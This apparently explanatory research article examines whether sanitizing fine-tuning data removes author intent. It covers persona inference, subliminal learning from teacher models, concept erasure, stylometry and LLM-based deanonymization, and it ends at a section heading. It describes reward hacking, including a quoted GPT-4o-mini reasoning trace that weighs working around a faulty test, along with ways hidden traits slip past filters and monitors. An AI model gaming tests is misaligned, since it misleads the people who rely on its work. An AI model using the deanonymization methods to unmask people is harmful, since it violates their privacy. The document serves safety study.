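# Can sanitizing training data remove the author's intent that models pick up?

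## What a text reveals about its author and what sanitizing removes

Sanitizing training data means removing or rewriting unwanted content before a language model learns from it. Developers use it to keep out private information, abusive language, dangerous know-how and code that cheats. They focus mainly on content, assuming that the rest of the text should be safe to learn from once the bad parts are gone. But a text also carries traces of who wrote it and why, in its wording, arrangement and choice of what to mention. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether author intent, meaning the purpose, persona or values behind a text, survives sanitizing and ends up in the trained model as a disposition. A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, such as a preference, a value or a habit of cheating.

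### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. Developers first pre-train it on a huge collection of documents, which teaches it to continue almost any kind of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically pairs of a prompt x and a response y. For each pair the training program computes a loss,

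−log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

and nudges the model's parameters in the direction that lowers it, which makes that response more probable next time. The prompt usually adds nothing to the sum. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark for comparing fine-tuned models, compute the loss on the assistant's responses only.

Every token of the response contributes to the training loss, including those the developer never thought about. If a response has 200 tokens of reasoning and 10 of code, 200 of the 210 terms in the loss come from the reasoning. A token that the model already expected barely changes the parameters, while a surprising one changes them a lot. So a correct answer that the model would have given anyway teaches it very little, and an unusual aside next to that answer may teach it more. Because the same parameters produce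 all of the model's responses, training on coding answers can also change how it responds in conversations about other subjects.

### Why predicting text involves modelling its author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, set out why a program that only predicts words would come to represent the people who wrote them. In his simplified picture, a writer has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and realises it as an utterance U:

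(B, D) ~ p(agent), I ~ p(I | B, D), U ~ p(U | I).

The training data contains only text, but an author's beliefs, desires and intentions shape that text, so a model that can infer them from the opening of a document will predict the rest better. For example, if an author has just asserted that rutabagas are sentient, predicting the next sentence well depends on what else such an author is likely to believe.

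Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, with no label saying who wrote what, and trained a small neural network to predict them. A linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time, which shows that the inferred author type was driving the output.

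Andreas cites a similar result with real text, a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and the researchers could make generated reviews positive or negative by fixing its value. Andreas concludes only that models "sometimes" infer "approximate, partial" representations of an author's state.

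Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the argument from pre-training to fine-tuning. On their account, a pre-trained model can simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They predict that training a model to give response y to prompt x makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. They use this to explain emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. A programmer who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious in general. Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment more strictly. They count only misbehaviour that fine-tuning has increased, on prompts and in content outside the training domain, and they exclude failures caused by a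 loss of ability.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. It argues that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona, and that it depends on how close a new prompt lies to the training data in the model's internal representations. The claim that prediction rewards inferring the author seems fairly secure, but it is much less settled whether fine-tuning changes behaviour through that inference.

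### Four layers of a text

Suppose a small coding task is to write a function `min_of_three` that returns the smallest of three numbers. One of the tests provided is wrong because it expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. Two authors each submit some reasoning followed by the same correct line, `return min(x, y, z)`.

The careful author is invented for comparison and writes, "Python's min does this in one line, and it handles negative numbers too. One test expects 20 where the right answer is 0, so the test needs correcting." The other author is real: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which Azarbal and colleagues, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, instructed to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing (writing code to fit one particular test). It also begins with the built-in function and notices the faulty test. It then adds, "I could build a simple conditional structure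 to work around the incorrect expectations", but decides to write the correct logic first.

The differences between the two answers fall into four layers.

- Content is what the text says. The code is identical and both authors report the bad test, but only GPT-4o-mini brings up a workaround.
- Style is wording and punctuation. The careful author states flatly that the test needs correcting, where GPT-4o-mini hedges about "potential misstatements".
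- Structure is order, layout and the steps of the reasoning. The careful author settles the function and then disposes of the test. GPT-4o-mini goes from the function to the tests to a way round them, and reaches the correct code as a provisional choice.
- Selection is what the author chose to include out of everything that would have fitted. One author spends words on negative numbers, the other on what the tests expect.

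If the sentence about the workaround is deleted, any remaining differences between the two answers are in style, structure and selection. These categories overlap somewhat with content, since a filter that looks for talk of cheating would treat that sentence as content, but it is also a step in the reasoning.

Style has been studied longer than the other layers. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, uses it to identify authors or infer their traits. In *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, Wang (2023) shows how much choice a writer has with six sentences that mean practically the same thing, including "We could not find the right care-giver for her" and "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament". Writers develop habits in choosing among such options. Wang also counts a writer's habitual layout as style, but here it falls under structure because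 some sanitizing methods change the wording and leave the layout alone.

The selection of examples for a dataset can be invisible in any single example. Domingues and colleagues mention fine-tuning sets whose items are individually innocuous, such as plain facts that imply a particular persona only when taken together. In an extreme case, the person or program responsible for the dataset wrote none of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes Logit-Linear Selection, a technique that scores existing data by how well it agrees with a model under a chosen prompt and keeps a subset based on the scores.

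### What each sanitizing method touches

Developers have four main methods, and often stack them.

| Method | Content | Style | Structure | Selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword or classifier filter | drops examples on unwanted subjects | same as before in the examples that stay | same as before | adds the developer's choice of examples to the author's |
| Outcome filter | drops examples with a bad final answer | same as before | same as before | favours examples that end well |
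| Redaction | masks or deletes specific details | nearly all stays | nearly all stays | loses only the masked details |
| Paraphrase by a model | stays, by design | the paraphraser's wording replaces the author's | stays in sentence-by-sentence rewriting, may change in freer rewriting | mostly stays |

A content filter drops training examples based on their content. The crudest kind matches keywords. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects the models that train on it, used keyword patterns that flagged 9.30% of the pre-training data. The researchers preferred false alarms to misses and called the method unsuitable for production. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering as a safeguard for openly released models, tested two filters. One rejected every document with two or more blocked terms, and the milder one sent those documents to a small classifier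 for review. For the multilingual model *Apertus* (2025), developers trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. A toxicity classifier probably responds to tone as well as subject, but it can only keep or drop a document, so the documents it keeps retain their original wording.

Outcome filters keep an example if its final answer is acceptable, however the author got there. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to sample several solutions to a problem from a model and keep those with correct final answers. Both answers to `min_of_three` would pass. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the making of a large open model, describes a stricter outcome filter. During reinforcement learning, where the model tries tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts, a second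 model checks software solutions that have passed their tests for cheating, but it sees only the final code change. Reflection AI also monitors the model's reasoning for signs that it intends to cheat, but doesn't directly reward or penalize that reasoning in training.

Redaction removes particular details, usually personal ones. Reflection AI, for example, scrubs sensitive personal information from all of its pre-training data. Redaction does little to change style. Wang assumes that people who want to stay anonymous have already removed such details, and treats identifying authors from the remaining text as the problem still to solve. Wang describes a simple kind of classifier that needs only the frequencies of words like "is" and "that", which no redaction tool would mask.

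Paraphrase goes further because it replaces the wording itself. Reflection AI turns online help threads into standalone questions, removes personal and site-specific context, and varies the phrasing so that no question is a verbatim copy. It then gets a new answer to each question, written without access to the one the original poster accepted. Little of the poster's style can survive this, but the choice of problem does. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used a stricter version for research. One model paraphrases single sentences with instructions to preserve their meaning, a second model scores each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and any that score 0.95 or below are discarded. But a paraphraser is also an author, so it removes one writer's style and adds its own, along with whatever that style carries.

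Which part of an example is sanitized also matters. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that paraphrases the prompts in a suspect dataset but not the responses, which are the part the loss is computed on.

### Authors that are models

"Author" here means a person, a model, or a model under a particular prompt. In most fine-tuning experiments on this question, the author is a model. The model that writes the training data is usually called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. Hu and colleagues list several ways to give a teacher a trait: putting it in the system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation), fine-tuning the teacher on it, or steering the teacher by altering its internal activations as it writes.

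The best-known effect in such experiments is subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. In the standard procedure, an experimenter instructs the teacher to adopt a trait, say a love of cats, and collects its responses to unrelated requests, such as continuing a series of numbers. The experimenter then fine-tunes a student on those responses, without ever showing it the instruction to love cats, and asks it about animals.

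Models are convenient authors to study because the experimenter knows exactly what the trait is and can switch it off. Gisler and colleagues used one model, GPT-4.1 nano, both with a system prompt declaring love for an animal and with no system prompt, and compared the resulting students. Experimenters can't do this with people, who differ from each other in many ways and whose purposes an outsider has to guess. But the "intent" of a prompted model is only a sentence or two of instruction, much simpler than most human motives, so results from models may not apply to human authors.

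Developers also use prompted authors in ordinary training. To make safety training data, Reflection AI gives a model its safety policy and samples reasoning and answers to difficult requests. A judge model throws out the bad samples, and another model rewrites the rest so they don't read like a recital of the policy. The student then trains on the rewritten samples without seeing the policy. In this case, the developer wants the student to pick up the author's disposition without the instruction that produced it. The reasoning still discusses safety principles openly, so ordinary content could account for the transfer. But the steps are similar to those in the experiments where the trait is unwanted.

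### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of this subject tend to run together claims that need different evidence.

- A trait is detectable: some procedure can tell texts by authors with the trait from texts by authors without it, better than chance. This is author profiling, which infers traits. Author attribution, which names the writer, is a separate task.
- A student acquires the trait: after training on the text, a model shows the trait more than the same model does after training on comparable text by an author without it.
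- Sanitizing prevents this: the difference disappears when the text goes through the sanitizing step before training.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) divides transmission into two stages. The teacher leaves statistical signals in its outputs, and the student acquires the trait by training on them. The first stage can happen without the second. Hu and colleagues recovered a teacher's trait from datasets that had not passed it on to the student. A student can acquire a trait only if the data contain some signal of it, but the people inspecting the data may have no tool that finds that signal. Because the detector and the student may rely on different features, a rewritten text may still pass on the trait even if a detector misses it, and a text whose author remains easy to recognise could be harmless to train on.

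Testing detection requires a classifier and texts it has not seen. Testing acquisition requires a close comparison between two students. Domingues and colleagues, for instance, pair twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets with a control that has the same prompts but well-behaved responses. Testing prevention requires four students, one for each combination of author (with or without the trait) and text (raw or sanitized). If an experimenter leaves out the two students trained on raw text, a student without the trait is not evidence that sanitizing worked, since it might not have acquired the trait from the raw text either.

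## Why removing content need not remove intent

Some limits on sanitizing can be derived from probability theory alone, without training a student model. They concern how much a text can reveal about its author, and therefore how much a student could pick up from it.

### Mutual information

Let A be the author's intent, X the text and Z the sanitized text. To keep things simple, A has two values, well-meaning and ill-meaning. The entropy H(A) measures a reader's uncertainty about A before seeing the text, and H(A | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference:

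I(A; X) = H(A) − H(A | X).

If the two kinds of author are equally common, H(A) is 1 bit. The mutual information between text and author is 1 bit if you can always tell from the text which kind of author wrote it, and 0 if both kinds write any given text equally often.

A sanitizer normally has only the text to work from, so anything it passes on about the author must come through X. For any such chain A → X → Z, the data processing inequality holds:

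I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) state in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with any other variable. A student model's parameters are computed from the sanitized data, so they can't hold more information about the author's intent than that data does. If sanitizing made the data independent of intent, no training method could recover the intent from it. But this rule doesn't guarantee that sanitizing removes any information about intent. Deleting telephone numbers, for example, removes none if authors with bad intentions give them out just as often as everyone else.

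### The price of independence

Making sanitized text independent of the author's intent can lose useful information when that intent affects which true and useful facts the author includes. Suppose a medicine has a real side effect, and 80% of guides by well-meaning authors warn about it but only 20% of guides by ill-meaning authors do. A sanitizer that can't see the author includes the warning with probability p if the original had it and with probability q if it didn't. The sanitized guides then carry the warning at rates of 0.8p + 0.2q and 0.2p + 0.8q. Independence requires these rates to be equal, which happens only if p = q, so whether a sanitized guide has the warning can't depend on whether the original did. The developer can remove the warning from every guide, which loses a useful fact, or add it to every guide. Adding it requires already knowing the pharmacology, and is closer to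 writing the guide than cleaning it.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a general bound. When I(A; Z) = 0, Z can keep at most H(X | A) bits of information about the original text, where H(X | A) measures the variation among texts by the same kind of author. Keeping u bits therefore leaks at least u − H(X | A) bits about A. The loss of information can be greater than this bound suggests. For the warning alone, the bound would let 0.72 bits survive, but the calculation above shows that none can.

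*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) shows that a representation can drop everything about a trait and still keep everything about the target the developer wants to preserve, if the two are unrelated. When they are related, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound on the combined error across groups. An author's spelling habits are probably almost unrelated to what the developer wants to keep, but the author's choice of which side effects to mention is substantially related to it.

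### Weak traces add up

Suppose a harmless phrase occurs in 10% of texts by well-meaning authors and 11% of texts by ill-meaning ones. If a reader initially considers both kinds of author equally likely, seeing the phrase in one text raises the probability that its author is ill-meaning from 50% to only about 52%. Its absence raises the probability that the author is well-meaning by even less.

Now suppose that a whole dataset comes from one kind of author and that its texts are independent of each other. The odds from separate texts multiply, so their logarithms add. If the authors are ill-meaning, the expected evidence per text is

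0.11 ln(0.11/0.10) + 0.89 ln(0.89/0.90) ≈ 0.00054 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. Over 10,000 texts this comes to about 5.4 nats, or odds of roughly 220 to 1. The same thing shows up in simple counts. Well-meaning authors would use the phrase about 1,000 times and ill-meaning ones about 1,100 times, with a standard deviation of around 30. A reader who draws the line at 1,050 will be right about 95% of the time.

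A filter that scores texts one at a time will pass them all if each is harmless, even when together they identify their author. If one clue is a phrase that appears in a tenth of the texts, removing it by dropping texts would discard a tenth of the data. Deleting only the phrase would keep the rest of each text, but someone would have to know to look for it, and an author's habits may leave thousands of similar clues.

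The example makes the reader's task easier in some ways than it would be in practice. Real texts by one author repeat each other, so the evidence builds up more slowly than it would from independent texts. The reader also has to know both rates in advance. If many authors with different aims contributed to the dataset, pooling their texts reveals only the mixture of aims.

### Why an outcome filter leaves the prompt's influence

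When the author is a prompted model, the intent is the system prompt s. Let x be the task and y the answer. An outcome filter sets the probability of unacceptable answers to zero and scales up the rest:

p(y | x, s, kept) = p(y | x, s) / P(kept | x, s).

Filtering divides the probability of every acceptable answer to a task by the same number, so any two acceptable answers keep the relative odds that the prompt gave them. If the prompt made one acceptable answer three times as likely as another, it is still three times as likely after filtering. Here is an example for the `min_of_three` task, with invented figures.

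| Answer | Prompt to pass the tests, before → after filtering | Prompt to write correct code, before → after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Special-cased code | 50% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
| Correct code, reasoning mentions a workaround | 30% → 60% | 5% → 5% |
| Correct code, no mention | 20% → 40% | 90% → 95% |

The filter removes every cheating answer, but the surviving answers still depend heavily on the prompt. After filtering, the odds that an answer mentioning a workaround came from the first prompt rise from 6:1 to about 11:1. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies to the filter's entire output, including the gaps where it dropped answers.

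Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe a prompted teacher's outputs as "explained" by the system prompt, because they are on average more likely with the prompt than without it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) measures this for single texts with a version of the Logit-Linear Selection score:

[log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)] / |y|,

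where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The researchers scored 50,000 existing examples, after dropping any that contained a forbidden keyword, and kept the 150 with the highest positive scores.

### Attempts to erase an author's traits

Researchers have tried to erase authors' traits directly from the vectors (lists of numbers) that networks compute from text, rather than from the text itself. They began mostly out of concern for fairness, for example to stop a system that screens job applications from using an applicant's gender.

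Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to predict whether tweets were positive or negative. An encoder turned each tweet into a vector, and a classifier made the prediction from that vector. They balanced the data so that the author's race was unrelated to the right answer, but a separate classifier could still predict race from the vectors with 64.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

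Elazar and Goldberg then added an adversary, a classifier that tries to predict race from the vector while training adjusts the encoder to make it fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was down to 49.0%, but a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished vectors, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. On three other pairings of task and attribute, which covered race, gender and age, new classifiers scored between 57.3% and 63.1%. The adversary failed because the encoder had learned to defeat that particular classifier.

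Using a larger adversary, giving it more weight or adding more adversaries, up to five, reduced the leak in some cases but never stopped it completely. With ten adversaries, the network could no longer learn its main task. To see what the new classifiers relied on, Elazar and Goldberg looked for tweets that at least nine out of ten of these classifiers labeled correctly. Some contained dialect spellings, but others were as ordinary as "Been doing Spanish homework for 2 hours." The race labels were themselves estimates based partly on the words in the tweets, which makes race unusually easy to recover. Age and gender, whose labels came from users' profiles, also leaked.

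Later methods come with guarantees of differing strength. *LEACE* (2023) covers linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector, and it gives a formula for the smallest edit that makes the averages equal. The guarantee doesn't extend to other classifiers. For example, if one group's values are all 0 and the other's are half −1 and half +1, the averages match, but a classifier that squares the values can separate the groups perfectly.

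Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover the erased attribute after earlier nonlinear methods were applied. Their method, Obliviator, gradually reduces a measure of dependence that in theory reaches zero only at full independence. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove a guarantee that holds against any classifier if the erased vector is exactly independent of the attribute and the two together are enough to reconstruct the original. They don't claim that training reaches these ideal conditions. They also assume that the attribute is unrelated to everything worth keeping, and acknowledge that full erasure and full preservation are otherwise incompatible.

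A check on the whole dataset can also miss what remains within one topic. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with images, including chest X-rays where the task was to diagnose a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube. After they applied LEACE, an attack that tried to detect the tube across all the X-rays did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that when task and attribute are associated, linear erasure over the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leak linear information about the attribute within groups that share a task label.

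Even these guarantees don't extend to cleaning a text dataset, because there is no formula for subtracting an average from a paragraph. Studies have tested how well people and programs can hide a text's author in practice by rewriting it.

### The subliminal learning theorem

While the results so far concern what a detector could find, Cloud and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem in *Subliminal Learning* about what a student learns. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same parameters θ₀, and the teacher moves a small distance Δ as it acquires a trait. The student then takes one small gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. To a first approximation, that step can't move the student's parameters away from the teacher's, and it moves them partly towards the teacher's if the teacher's change affected the outputs used for training.

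Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short derivation. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and a gradient step that reduces this difference moves the student in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

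The training inputs matter only through J. A content filter that drops examples removes rows from J, but the overlap stays positive as long as the change affects some remaining output, whether or not that output is related to the trait.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive, however. The student has to imitate the teacher's own outputs, so the theorem doesn't cover text that another model has paraphrased. Sampled text is also only a noisy record of the teacher's output probabilities. If a teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, its parameters haven't changed, so the theorem applies only insofar as a small change of parameters would have the same effect as the prompt.

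The theorem also covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*) tested longer training on a small image classifier with ten outputs for digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same parameters and trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified digits with 55% accuracy, where chance is 10%. On average, the student's updates barely aligned with the direction that improves digit classification (cosine similarity 0.0075, where 1 is perfect alignment), but the alignment was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

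As with the harmless phrase, a very weak signal was enough because it kept pointing in the same direction. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) states formally that the student ends up shifted towards the trait whenever the accumulated signal exceeds the accumulated noise, even if single updates are erratic.

Starting from the same parameters doesn't guarantee transfer. Zhang and Chen gave teacher image classifiers a hidden fault, confusing trousers with sandals, and trained students with the same starting parameters to match the teachers' outputs only on digits. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, essentially none of the fault carried over, because it barely affected the teachers' outputs on digits. In a setup like Kitkana and Arora's, they also found that transfer weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting parameters.

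A shared start is not strictly necessary either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a small language model trained as a student preferred its teacher's animal more strongly than any control did. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their pre-training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

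### Present in the data, but not necessarily learned

The mutual information argument assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain full information about an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't break the code. They therefore define usable information relative to a particular family of predictors. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, since the processing only makes existing information easier to use. So in principle, sanitizing could make an author's intent easier to learn by removing distracting material.

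Even if a student learns a trace, its disposition need not change. In the earlier example, a student that expects the phrase in 10% of texts trains on texts by ill-meaning authors, where it occurs in 11%. Learning the new rate can lower the student's average loss by 0.00054 nats per text, exactly the amount of evidence each text carries about the author. But the student can do this by using the phrase slightly more often, without becoming ill-meaning.

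Which of these a student learns depends partly on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences, generated by a teacher prompted to love cats. When they updated all of the student's parameters, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of added parameters, it did so 87% of the time.

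## How accurately authors and their traits can be read from text

Most measurements of how much real texts reveal about their authors concern identity, because the true author is on record. There is less evidence on traits and very little on intent, because hardly anyone records why people wrote what they wrote.

### How stylometry works

Classical stylometry counts features of text that writers rarely think about. The best known are function words such as "the", "of" and "upon", which depend less on the topic than nouns do. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used them to decide who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers, essays published under a pseudonym in support of the US Constitution. One clue was that Alexander Hamilton wrote "upon" far more often than James Madison.

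Burrows' Delta, a standard measure of the distance between two writers' styles, starts from the frequencies of the most common words. It turns each frequency into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for all the texts, so that very common words don't swamp the rest. The distance between authors A and B over n words is then

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σᵢ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|.

If A uses "but" one standard deviation more than average and B uses it half a standard deviation less than average, that word adds 1.5 to the sum of the differences between them. The method attributes an anonymous text to the candidate with the smallest distance from it.

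Other methods count short sequences of characters. The sequence "ises" appears more often in texts by people who write "emphasises" than by people who write "emphasizes". Such counts also pick up punctuation, word endings and typing habits. Newer methods leave the choice of features to a neural network, which learns to turn texts into vectors so that texts by the same author lie close together. It is hard to tell which features the network uses. Since people tend to return to the same subjects, it can do well partly by recognising topics.

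Accuracy depends heavily on the number of candidates. On emails from the energy company Enron, one classifier picked the right author 94% of the time from 10 candidates and 81% of the time from 50. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) named the right author from 100,000 candidates in over 20% of cases. When they let the classifier abstain, over 80% of its answers were right, but it correctly identified only half as many authors. Given a single blog post, it was right about 7.5% of the time. Earlier work had stopped at about 300 authors, and accuracy fell only gently as the pool grew, according to a post about the study, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012).

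Language models can now compare texts for authorship themselves. In *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) split a large pool of texts into small groups and had a model choose the one in each group most likely to share an author with an anonymous text. They then regrouped the chosen texts and repeated the process. On anonymised peer reviews, this method found texts by the same author among tens of thousands, with accuracy well above chance.

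### Naming the author of a single text

These methods all need other writing by the candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, instead gave a model one text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web search or other tools, no list of candidates and no writing samples, so it could use only the text and what it had learned in training.

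Their largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names ever became public, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, or 50.1% if the name had to match exactly. Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, scored 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 37.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%.

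The comparison with 7.5% in 2012 is loose. Knowing that a text is a review for a machine learning conference already narrows the candidates to some thousands of people, while the 2012 classifier had to choose among 100,000 bloggers. But that classifier had samples of every candidate's writing, and the newer models had none.

Success in identifying an author depended mostly on how familiar the model was with that person. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, where it had to supply a username, it gave the right one for 31% of 1,258 comments. Its accuracy was 69% for users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over a year, and 2% for users with none. It identified only 26% of the users at least once. More reasoning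 helped most with accounts that were slightly familiar to the model, raising accuracy from 8% at the lowest effort to 38% at the highest.

Identifying a familiar author is different from inferring a stranger's intent. Fable 5.2 recognised Joyce Carol Oates in a new short story by drawing on years of her published work. A model has no such record for a stranger who writes training data for a hidden purpose, so a high score at naming reviewers is little evidence of whether it could infer that purpose. It might still do so, because it may have been trained on text by thousands of other dishonest authors and could recognise the kind of author without knowing the individual.

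One of the study's smaller experiments bears more directly on what training leaves behind. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they post in, and asked for two comments in each user's style. They then separately asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had already identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 that it neither knew nor had identified. Training had apparently left the model able to write recognisably like particular people, at least by its own judgement. But it did so on request, and the experiment didn't test whether it was disposed to behave like them without being asked to.

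### How much of the clue is topic

A model might name a paper's authors because it knows who works on the subject. To check this, Desai and colleagues used 34 papers on language processing that were too new for Opus 5.5 to have seen in training and that a detector classified as human-written. They gave the model either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. They compared this with the usual task of naming an author from the full text.

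Keywords were enough to name one of the authors for 12% of papers, the title and abstract for 53%, and the full text for 76%. Broad topic therefore explains little of the accuracy, while a specific description of the research explains a lot. The full text also adds the methods, the choice of comparisons and the citations in the body, so its 23-point gain over the title and abstract isn't a measure of style. The questions also differed, and each of the 34 papers accounts for about 3 points.

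Other results also suggest that models identify authors from content. In a set of public reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work, against 17% of the rest. Across 5,000 ICML reviews, its answers were more often right when its explanation mentioned earlier research or technical reasoning, and less often right when the explanation mentioned the review's layout. The ICML result is only suggestive, because a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

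In practice, clues from content and style work together. Fable 5.2 identified one reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability* from a self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist interpretation of the evidence on income and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. By the model's account, the interpretation narrowed the field to a few specialists, and the spelling and phrasing eliminated most of them. Redaction might catch the self-description, and paraphrasing would remove the spelling. Neither would remove the interpretation, which may be partly why paraphrasing in the same study lowered accuracy but didn't prevent identification altogether.

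Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, rely mainly on content. A language model extracts identifying details from a user's posts, such as job, interests and chance disclosures. It also notes writing style, but only as far as a summary can describe it. The method then searches for similar profiles, has a model reason about the closest ones, and gives an answer only if confidence is high enough.

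Researchers tested a method for identifying people from their online posts, using Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They first removed the links and other direct identifiers. At a setting where 99% of its answers were correct, the method identified 45.1% of the users, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. Most of these identifications depended on the method's reasoning step, since search alone found 4.4% of the users. In a separate test, an agent with web access correctly identified 226 of 338 such users and gave 25 wrong answers.

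The study also tests redaction, because Lermen and colleagues had removed names, handles and personal links. The employers, interests and demographics they left in were enough to find two-thirds of the users. They note that people who once linked their accounts openly are probably easier to find than most. Matching Reddit users across film forums was much harder, with 2.8% found at the same 99% precision. Unlike the approach of Desai and colleagues, this method doesn't require the model to have prior information about the person, but it does need a body of posts and something to match them against.

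### Who had the ideas and who chose the words

Desai and colleagues also asked models whether a person or an AI model was responsible for a text, with its ideas and prose scored separately. Ideas are what the author decided to say, including claims, events and organisation, so they cover content, structure and selection. Prose is the wording, which is close to style. The table gives Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of 860 documents.

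| Ideas from | Prose from | Documents | Prose judged correctly | Ideas judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Person | 229 | 100% | 100% |
| Model | Person | 50 | 100% | 98% |
| Model | Model | 287 | 96.5% | 89.2% |
| Person | Model | 294 | 81.2% | 99.3% |

The second row is the most relevant to sanitizing because its 50 documents are stories that a model made up and people then retold in their own words. In one of them, about a lantern and a firefly, Fable 5.2 attributed 90% of the ideas to AI because of the stock plot choices and the moral stated at the end. It attributed only 10% of the prose to AI, citing slips such as "mistook greatness with size". The retelling had replaced the original model's wording but kept its plot and moral.

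Fifty stories from a single dataset are a small sample, and whether an author is a person or a machine is a much coarser property than what the author wanted. The result also depends on the detector. On the same stories, Opus 5.5 correctly identified where the ideas came from 64% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 30%, and IdeaLens, a classifier built for the purpose, 68%. A developer who had checked the stories with Argon would have wrongly concluded that retelling had mostly hidden the source of the ideas.

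### Which model wrote a text

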